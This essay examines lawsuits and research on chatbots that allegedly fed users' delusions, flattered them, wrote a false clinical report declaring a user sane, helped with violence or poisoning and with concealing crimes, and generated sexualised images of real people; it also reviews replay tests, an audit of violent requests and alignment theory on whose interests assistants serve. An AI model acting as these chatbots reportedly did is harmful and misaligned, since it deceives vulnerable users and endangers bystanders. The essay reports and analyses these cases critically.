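*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. Many participants came from a support group and journalists referred others, so the sample may be as skewed as the lawsuits. But the researchers worked from the logs themselves, whereas readers of a complaint see only the passages a lawyer has picked.

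The researchers found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. Chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper's introduction and a chart put the rate of encouragement at a third, but the results section gives 17%, which may be a slip because it is so close to the rate for discouraging violence. Either figure would be alarming, but both rest on a small number of messages from at most 19 people. The logs also can't show whether the encouragement made anyone more violent, because nobody knows what these users would have done without it.

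*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users to other models. At each step, the model received the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. A separate model scored that reply for behaviours linked to delusions. The table compares the original replies with those of two OpenAI models, the older GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

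| Behaviour in the reply | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Help with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies, but it did much better when it answered the same messages again. The researchers expected this because they had picked the conversations for their harmful replies. They add that the original chatbots may have had memory or hidden instructions that the test lacked. Lawyers choose quotations for a complaint in a similar way, so a quoted reply can be genuine and still be worse than what ChatGPT would usually have written at that point.

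Newer models were not always much safer. One version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content about 70% of the time. Longer conversations also made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 also became less likely to discourage violence as the history grew. This supports the plaintiffs' argument that safeguards weaken over months of use. But the researchers fixed the users' messages in advance, so the test can't show how a chatbot's replies change a person.

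Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, also tested how quickly models respond to signs that a user is becoming ill. They sent fifteen models the same thirty messages, one for each day, from a fictional user whose odd experiences develop into psychosis. GPT-4o, the model in the Soelberg case, did not treat the messages as a mental health problem until day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the Gavalas suit, was one of four that never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so by days 7 and 14 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot.

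These results fit the allegations in both suits, but they don't prove that either model made a user worse. The script was the same whatever the model replied, so the imaginary user would have deteriorated even if every answer had been perfect. Each model was also tested in only one conversation, and a second might have gone differently.

Other tests have their own limits. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses sixteen cases of twelve turns each, far shorter than Soelberg's hundreds of hours. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a language model plays a user based on old Reddit posts and can react to the chatbot. But the researchers warn that two models may reinforce each other in ways that real people would not. They also measured delusional language rather than belief.

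### An audit of requests about violence

The delusion tests look mainly for failures that mislead the user. In December 2025, researchers from the non-profit CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested more directly whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. They posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help in 18 violent scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The requests contained clues to the boys' motives, such as racist or misogynist language.

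ASIS International, a security industry association, reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported an average of 12% for all ten. If each chatbot received the same number of requests, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of their responses on average.

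The headline of that report quotes one chatbot's cheerful send-off to a supposed school shooter. That is clearly worse than giving a fact anyone could look up, but a single rate of "assistance" may not distinguish the two. CCDH also campaigns against technology companies, and it both wrote the requests and reported the results. Companies have replaced many of their models since December 2025, and GPT-5.4 almost never helped with harm in the replay test, which suggests that at least some newer models may do better.

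Even so, the audit is good evidence that chatbots often helped people who had given strong hints of violent intent, without any long relationship or delusion to explain it. It can't show that such help leads to attacks, because none of the testers was planning one. To learn that, researchers would need to know what real attackers could have done without the answers. They can't run an experiment, so the evidence must come from the chat logs and police files of actual attacks, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them.

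## Whether the chatbots served their users

The chat logs and complaints that are now public allow a rough comparison of how the chatbots treated their users. Three useful questions are whether the output did what the user asked, whether it was good for the user, and whether an assistant that cared only about the user's welfare would have acted differently.

Comparing the chatbot with an imaginary assistant that looks after its user properly, but gives no weight to anyone else, helps show what went wrong. If that assistant would have acted in a way that spared the victim, looking after the user properly would have been enough to protect her. If it would have acted as the real chatbot did, she could have been safe only if the chatbot also gave some weight to her interests.

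In the table, "alleged" means that an answer depends on claims no court has tested. The answers in the last column are matters of judgement, even where the facts are clear.

| User | Did the output do what the user asked? | Was it good for the user? | Would an assistant that cared only about the user have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Mostly; he looked for approval and got it | No, apart from the message that his purpose was to live | Yes, it would have opposed a plan he expected to die in |
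| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Partly; it agreed with him but gave him a false evaluation (alleged) | No (alleged) | Yes, it would have doubted his beliefs and sent him to a doctor (alleged) |
| Phoenix Ikner | Yes, it answered his questions | Almost certainly not, if he was the gunman (alleged) | Probably, at least on the last morning (alleged) |
| Jesse Van Rootselaar | Yes (alleged) | No (alleged) | Yes (alleged) |
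| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | Yes, it wrote the reports (alleged) | No (alleged) | Yes, it would have urged treatment (alleged) |
| Cheryl Gates | Yes (alleged) | No (alleged) | Probably, though this depends on her chance of being caught (alleged) |
| Grok users | Yes | It made little difference to most | Mostly no |

Caring properly for the user would probably have changed the output in every case except Grok's, which seems to support the single-principal reading, in which the chatbots failed the people they were meant to serve. But counting rows is a poor way to decide, because the Grok row covers more than a million pictures while each of the others covers one person, and because several rows combine very different outputs.

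It can be hard to tell what a user asked for. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that Soelberg, after seeing a glitch in a news programme, asked ChatGPT about his ability to separate illusion from reality, and that it told him he was seeing "not with eyes, but with revelation". ChatGPT ended the false clinical report he requested by blaming the test: "we tried to measure him with the wrong ruler", according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* (the title is mistaken, as Greenwich is in Connecticut). If Soelberg only wanted reassurance, ChatGPT did what he asked, but if he sincerely wanted to know whether he was ill, it failed him in the instruction sense as well as the welfare sense.

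### Chatbots that failed their users

Some of these users fared about as badly as their victims. Soelberg and Van Rootselaar died, and Chail is serving a nine-year sentence that started in a high-security hospital. On the single-principal reading, the harms to users and victims are connected, because the chatbots endangered other people by first harming the user.

The victims' lawyers often describe the chatbots as having failed their users too. Jay Edelson, who represents Suzanne Adams's estate, told Courthouse News that AI had taken "mentally unstable people" and created "conspiracy-filled realities" that could lead to innocent third parties being harmed. According to Fortune, the estate says ChatGPT should have recognised the danger, challenged Soelberg's delusions and directed him to real help. Challenging his delusions and getting him help would have been right even if only Soelberg's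 interests mattered.

Adams was upset that her son had turned off the printer, which he did because it blinked whenever he walked past. ChatGPT allegedly explained the blinking as "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". It would have needed little concern for Adams to offer a more ordinary explanation, which would have given her son one less reason to fear her.

Chail's case offers some evidence that concern for the user alone can protect somebody else. According to Hilliard, Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, his Replika companion, so Sarai was better placed than almost anyone to object to the plan. Sarai had told him that his purpose was to live. The remark was about his life, not the Queen's, but the judge accepted that remembering it led him to give up. That finding depends heavily on Chail's own word, though, and in the early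 hours of Christmas Day he had tried to email his sister that he didn't think a lot could have stopped him.

The main objection to the single-principal reading is that nearly every violent crime also ruins the person who commits it. A chatbot that helped a sane bank robber would have served him badly too, if the police caught him. If any help with violence counts as a failure to serve the user, the reading fits almost every case and explains very little about what was wrong with the chatbot. It also makes the quality of the service depend on luck, because advice to a poisoner would count as good service as long as he got away with the crime.

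One way to judge whether a chatbot served its user is to ask whether its output would still have been bad for him if he had never hurt anybody. In Soelberg's case it would have been. He was losing touch with reality, and an official-looking report that he was sane would make a man in that state less likely to see a real doctor. Chail's companion told him that he was not delusional and agreed that death would unite them, which was dangerous for a suicidal nineteen-year-old even if he never went near Windsor. Doe's former boyfriend was writing scientific papers faster than he could read them, about a cure that nobody in medicine took seriously. He needed someone to tell him that nobody did, even before he sent any reports about Doe.

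Other outputs were bad for the user only because of the crime. Learning when the student union was busy would have done Ikner no harm if he had gone there for lunch. The alleged advice about poisoning would have done Cheryl Gates no harm if she had never used it. (Explaining a gun to a suicidal man is different, because he might use it on himself.)

The test can therefore produce different results for different parts of the same conversation. ChatGPT allegedly gave Van Rootselaar violent sexual material, which was bad for her regardless of what she did later. Its alleged praise for her ammunition device is harder to explain as a harm to her. The single-principal reading works well for cases involving delusions or neglected distress, but much less well for those involving practical help.

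A defender could answer that leaving out the crime is too strict, since anyone who cares about a friend will try to talk him out of a robbery for his own sake. That's true, and the friend doesn't need hindsight to know that robbers tend to end up in prison. But this argument protects victims only when the crime is likely to go badly for the person committing it. James Gates found a note in his wife's handwriting that allegedly included the words "Clear all convos", according to CBS News, and she allegedly asked ChatGPT about detection. An assistant that cared only about her would have had no reason to refuse if her chances of avoiding detection looked good enough and she would have been happier without him.

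An assistant that cared only about its user could be even worse for other people after a crime. A murderer usually benefits from hiding what he has done, so the assistant might help him hide it, as ChatGPT allegedly did in the deaths of the two University of South Florida students. Any explanation of why it shouldn't help has to mention the victims.

### Chatbots that served their users at other people's expense

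The multi-principal reading starts with people like Grok's users, who knew what they wanted and got it. The audit by CCDH and CNN supports this reading, since most of the chatbots often helped testers who posed as teenagers and hinted at violence.

OpenAI denies legal responsibility in the Florida State University cases, but its defence also fits this reading. If ChatGPT only supplied factual information, as the company argues in the motion Field reported, it gave a user the accurate answers he wanted, which is faithful service in the instruction sense. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT even told Ikner what kind of shooting would attract more national attention. That answer may well have been true, and it is hard to see how greater accuracy would have made it safer.

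A police referral is even harder to explain as a service to the user. OpenAI's test is whether there is a risk of harm "to others". A company acting for the user's sake would consider harm to the user, and would more naturally contact a relative or a doctor. Reporting Van Rootselaar might have saved her life, but that isn't why the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done it. They would presumably say the same even if the report had sent her to prison for decades.

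Serving one person can also hurt another when nobody means harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares. In each world, a user and a bystander walked towards their own goals, and an assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much someone's own actions affect where they end up over the next several steps. The assistant received no reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander.

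They then compared the bystander's empowerment with that assistant and with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random:

*bystander's loss = empowerment with the reference assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant*

The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. For example, an assistant may push a box out of the user's path and into someone else's.

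The paper also proves when such a loss must occur. Some moves help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant makes ten more of these moves than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 units. The total loss is at least 2 units, so the bystander ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions restore that much.

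These results show that a bystander can be harmed even when the user is neither malicious nor deluded. How often chatbots cause such harm remains unclear, because the simulated task was moving boxes, which is very different from conversation, and the simulated bystander couldn't learn to work around the assistant. The paper's real-world example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, leaving colleagues without one. People are not likely to sue over the loss of a meeting room, so this kind of harm would rarely appear in court.

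### Whether harmful answers are just mistakes

The main objection to the multi-principal reading is that developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that when a malicious user asks an AI agent for help, alignment training (training meant to make a model follow suitable goals and values) will often lead it to refuse. The paper adds that a principal's authority never overrides the law. If everyone already accepts these limits on obedience, a harmful answer may show only that a company trained its chatbot poorly.

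Some companies have written detailed guidance on protecting people other than their users. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance from Anthropic that compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Under the guidance, Claude should consider how many people a harm would affect and whether they consented. It should generally give more weight to harm it causes directly than to harm someone else freely chooses to commit with its help, and it must meet a higher standard when it takes actions nobody requested.

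Under that guidance, Grok's public posts would count as worse than the answers to Ikner, because Grok itself published the pictures. ChatGPT's conduct would also be especially serious if the chatbot, not Soelberg, first suggested that the printer was spying on him.

The objection is convincing for some of the worst allegations. Hardly anybody would defend helping Cheryl Gates with a poisoning or advising Van Rootselaar on getting around safeguards. If ChatGPT did these things, OpenAI needed its existing safeguards to work, not a new theory of what chatbots owe to strangers.

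But three of the cases do not fit this explanation. xAI's published instructions for Grok apparently had no rule against sexualising real adults, so Grok could not have misapplied one. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs mainly blame people at OpenAI who had read the chats and decided not to call the police. Better refusals by the chatbot would not have changed those people's duty to the town.

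Ikner's questions raise a different problem, because many of them would be acceptable from almost anyone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can still give help that is permissible each time but contributes to harm overall. Its examples are technical, such as interpreting logs or adapting existing code. A chatbot trained to judge one request at a time could follow its training and still answer every question in a dangerous series. A list of forbidden requests doesn't determine when innocent explanations have become too unlikely, or how much to inconvenience the many people who have one. Those decisions require a judgement about other people's safety.

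Calling these only mistakes would also weaken the single-principal reading. Under an influential framework from 2021, assistants were already supposed to be helpful, honest and harmless. By that standard, flattering Soelberg broke the rule on honesty, just as helping a poisoner would break the rule on harmlessness. So the existence of a rule can't show which kind of failure a case involves.

### One principal or many in alignment research

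Researchers were discussing the difference between serving one person and serving many before any of these suits were filed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classified AI systems by how many people delegate a task and how many systems carry it out. In "single/single delegation", one person or one well-organised institution relies on one system. The report was about human extinction, so it concerned much more powerful systems than chatbots.

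It said that most technical safety research had focused on single/single delegation, and warned that focusing on it alone "can be misleading". Once one person can get a powerful system to do what he wants, others will want to share control of it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers will also have reasons to sell copies, and competitors will try to build their own.

The warning describes the chatbot market fairly well, but the classification leaves out the people harmed in these cases. It covers only those who delegate tasks to a system, and Suzanne Adams delegated nothing to ChatGPT. Although she died, the classification would still treat her son's chats as one person relying on one system.

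The distinction between direct and social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) fits cases involving bystanders better. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everybody it affects. In one example, a social network's recommendation system increases engagement, as it was assigned to do, but also increases polarisation. If the user counts as the operator, Grok had direct alignment without social alignment, whereas ChatGPT arguably lacked both in Soelberg's case.

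Other writers have made similar complaints about the research. In 2021, Gabriel and Ghazavi observed in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion dealt with one person and one agent, and Yang and colleagues still found that focus in 2025. Authors have some incentive to call their own topic neglected, and Anthropic's guidance shows that at least one developer had not ignored it. But an instruction to consider other people doesn't settle how much weight to give them, which these writers say needs more work.

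Critch and Krueger also describe two views of how urgent that work is. An optimist would expect people to manage conflicts between users through ordinary institutions, as governments did when they agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A pessimist would expect institutions to fall behind, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in unexpected ways. Critch and Krueger don't predict which will happen, but think it wise to prepare early.

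The lawsuits are an ordinary institution that an optimist would rely on. So far they offer some support to each side. xAI restricted Grok about three weeks after opening image editing to everyone, which is quick for a response to public pressure, but users had made most of the pictures by then. The suits came even later for many of the people shown.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment, more than one of which can be present in a single case. A system may have the wrong objective, people may lack the information to supervise it, or it may serve some people's goals at the expense of others'. LaCroix calls anyone a system affects a principal, a definition that would include Adams. He argues that the three sources can make each other worse, but that fixing one doesn't guarantee any improvement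 in the others.

The ChatGPT cases involve different kinds of problems. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o to please people, the objective was flawed, because pleasing Soelberg was a poor substitute for helping him. No employee is known to have seen Ikner's chats in time, which is a problem of information. Reading them would not have been enough, though. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff did read Van Rootselaar's chats and still had to weigh her privacy against other people's safety.

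### The company as another interested party

A chatbot may also favour the company that made it over its user or other people. Gabriel and Keeling's chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It calls an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, or harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The table applies this definition to the cases.

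| Who benefits | Who loses | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Society | Grok undresses a stranger on request |
| Developer | User | ChatGPT flatters Soelberg to keep him using it (alleged) |
| Developer | Society | xAI gains subscribers from a feature that humiliates people (alleged) |
| Society | User | A company reports a harmless user to the police |
| The assistant itself | User or society | No clear example in these cases |
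| Nobody | User or society | A chatbot makes an error that helps no one |

The chapter says that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. The main difficulty is judging when an assistant harms others "disproportionately", since almost any useful service disadvantages somebody. A chatbot that helps one applicant write a better letter makes it slightly harder for the others to get the job. The chapter questions whether a developer can always settle such conflicts by adding up benefits and harms, and suggests that people have rights which limit what an assistant may do to them. This view fits the Grok cases, because Ashley St. Clair's objection to a sexualised picture of her doesn't weaken as more users enjoy it.

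The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o flattering to attract and keep customers. If so, the design would have served the company at the expense of both Soelberg and his mother, rather than serving the user at the expense of other people. This would also help to explain why OpenAI didn't serve its users better without outside pressure, even though any business would seem to want to.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes a remedy for companies that put their own interests before their users'. It argues that developers plausibly owe users the duties of a fiduciary, who must by law act in another person's interests, as a trustee does. These duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of candour would have required OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving Soelberg a false clinical report, and the duty of care would have required some response to his illness.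 Fulfilling either duty might have saved his mother, although OpenAI would have owed them only to him. The proposal would do little for St. Clair, because xAI would owe loyalty to the users who asked Grok to undress her.
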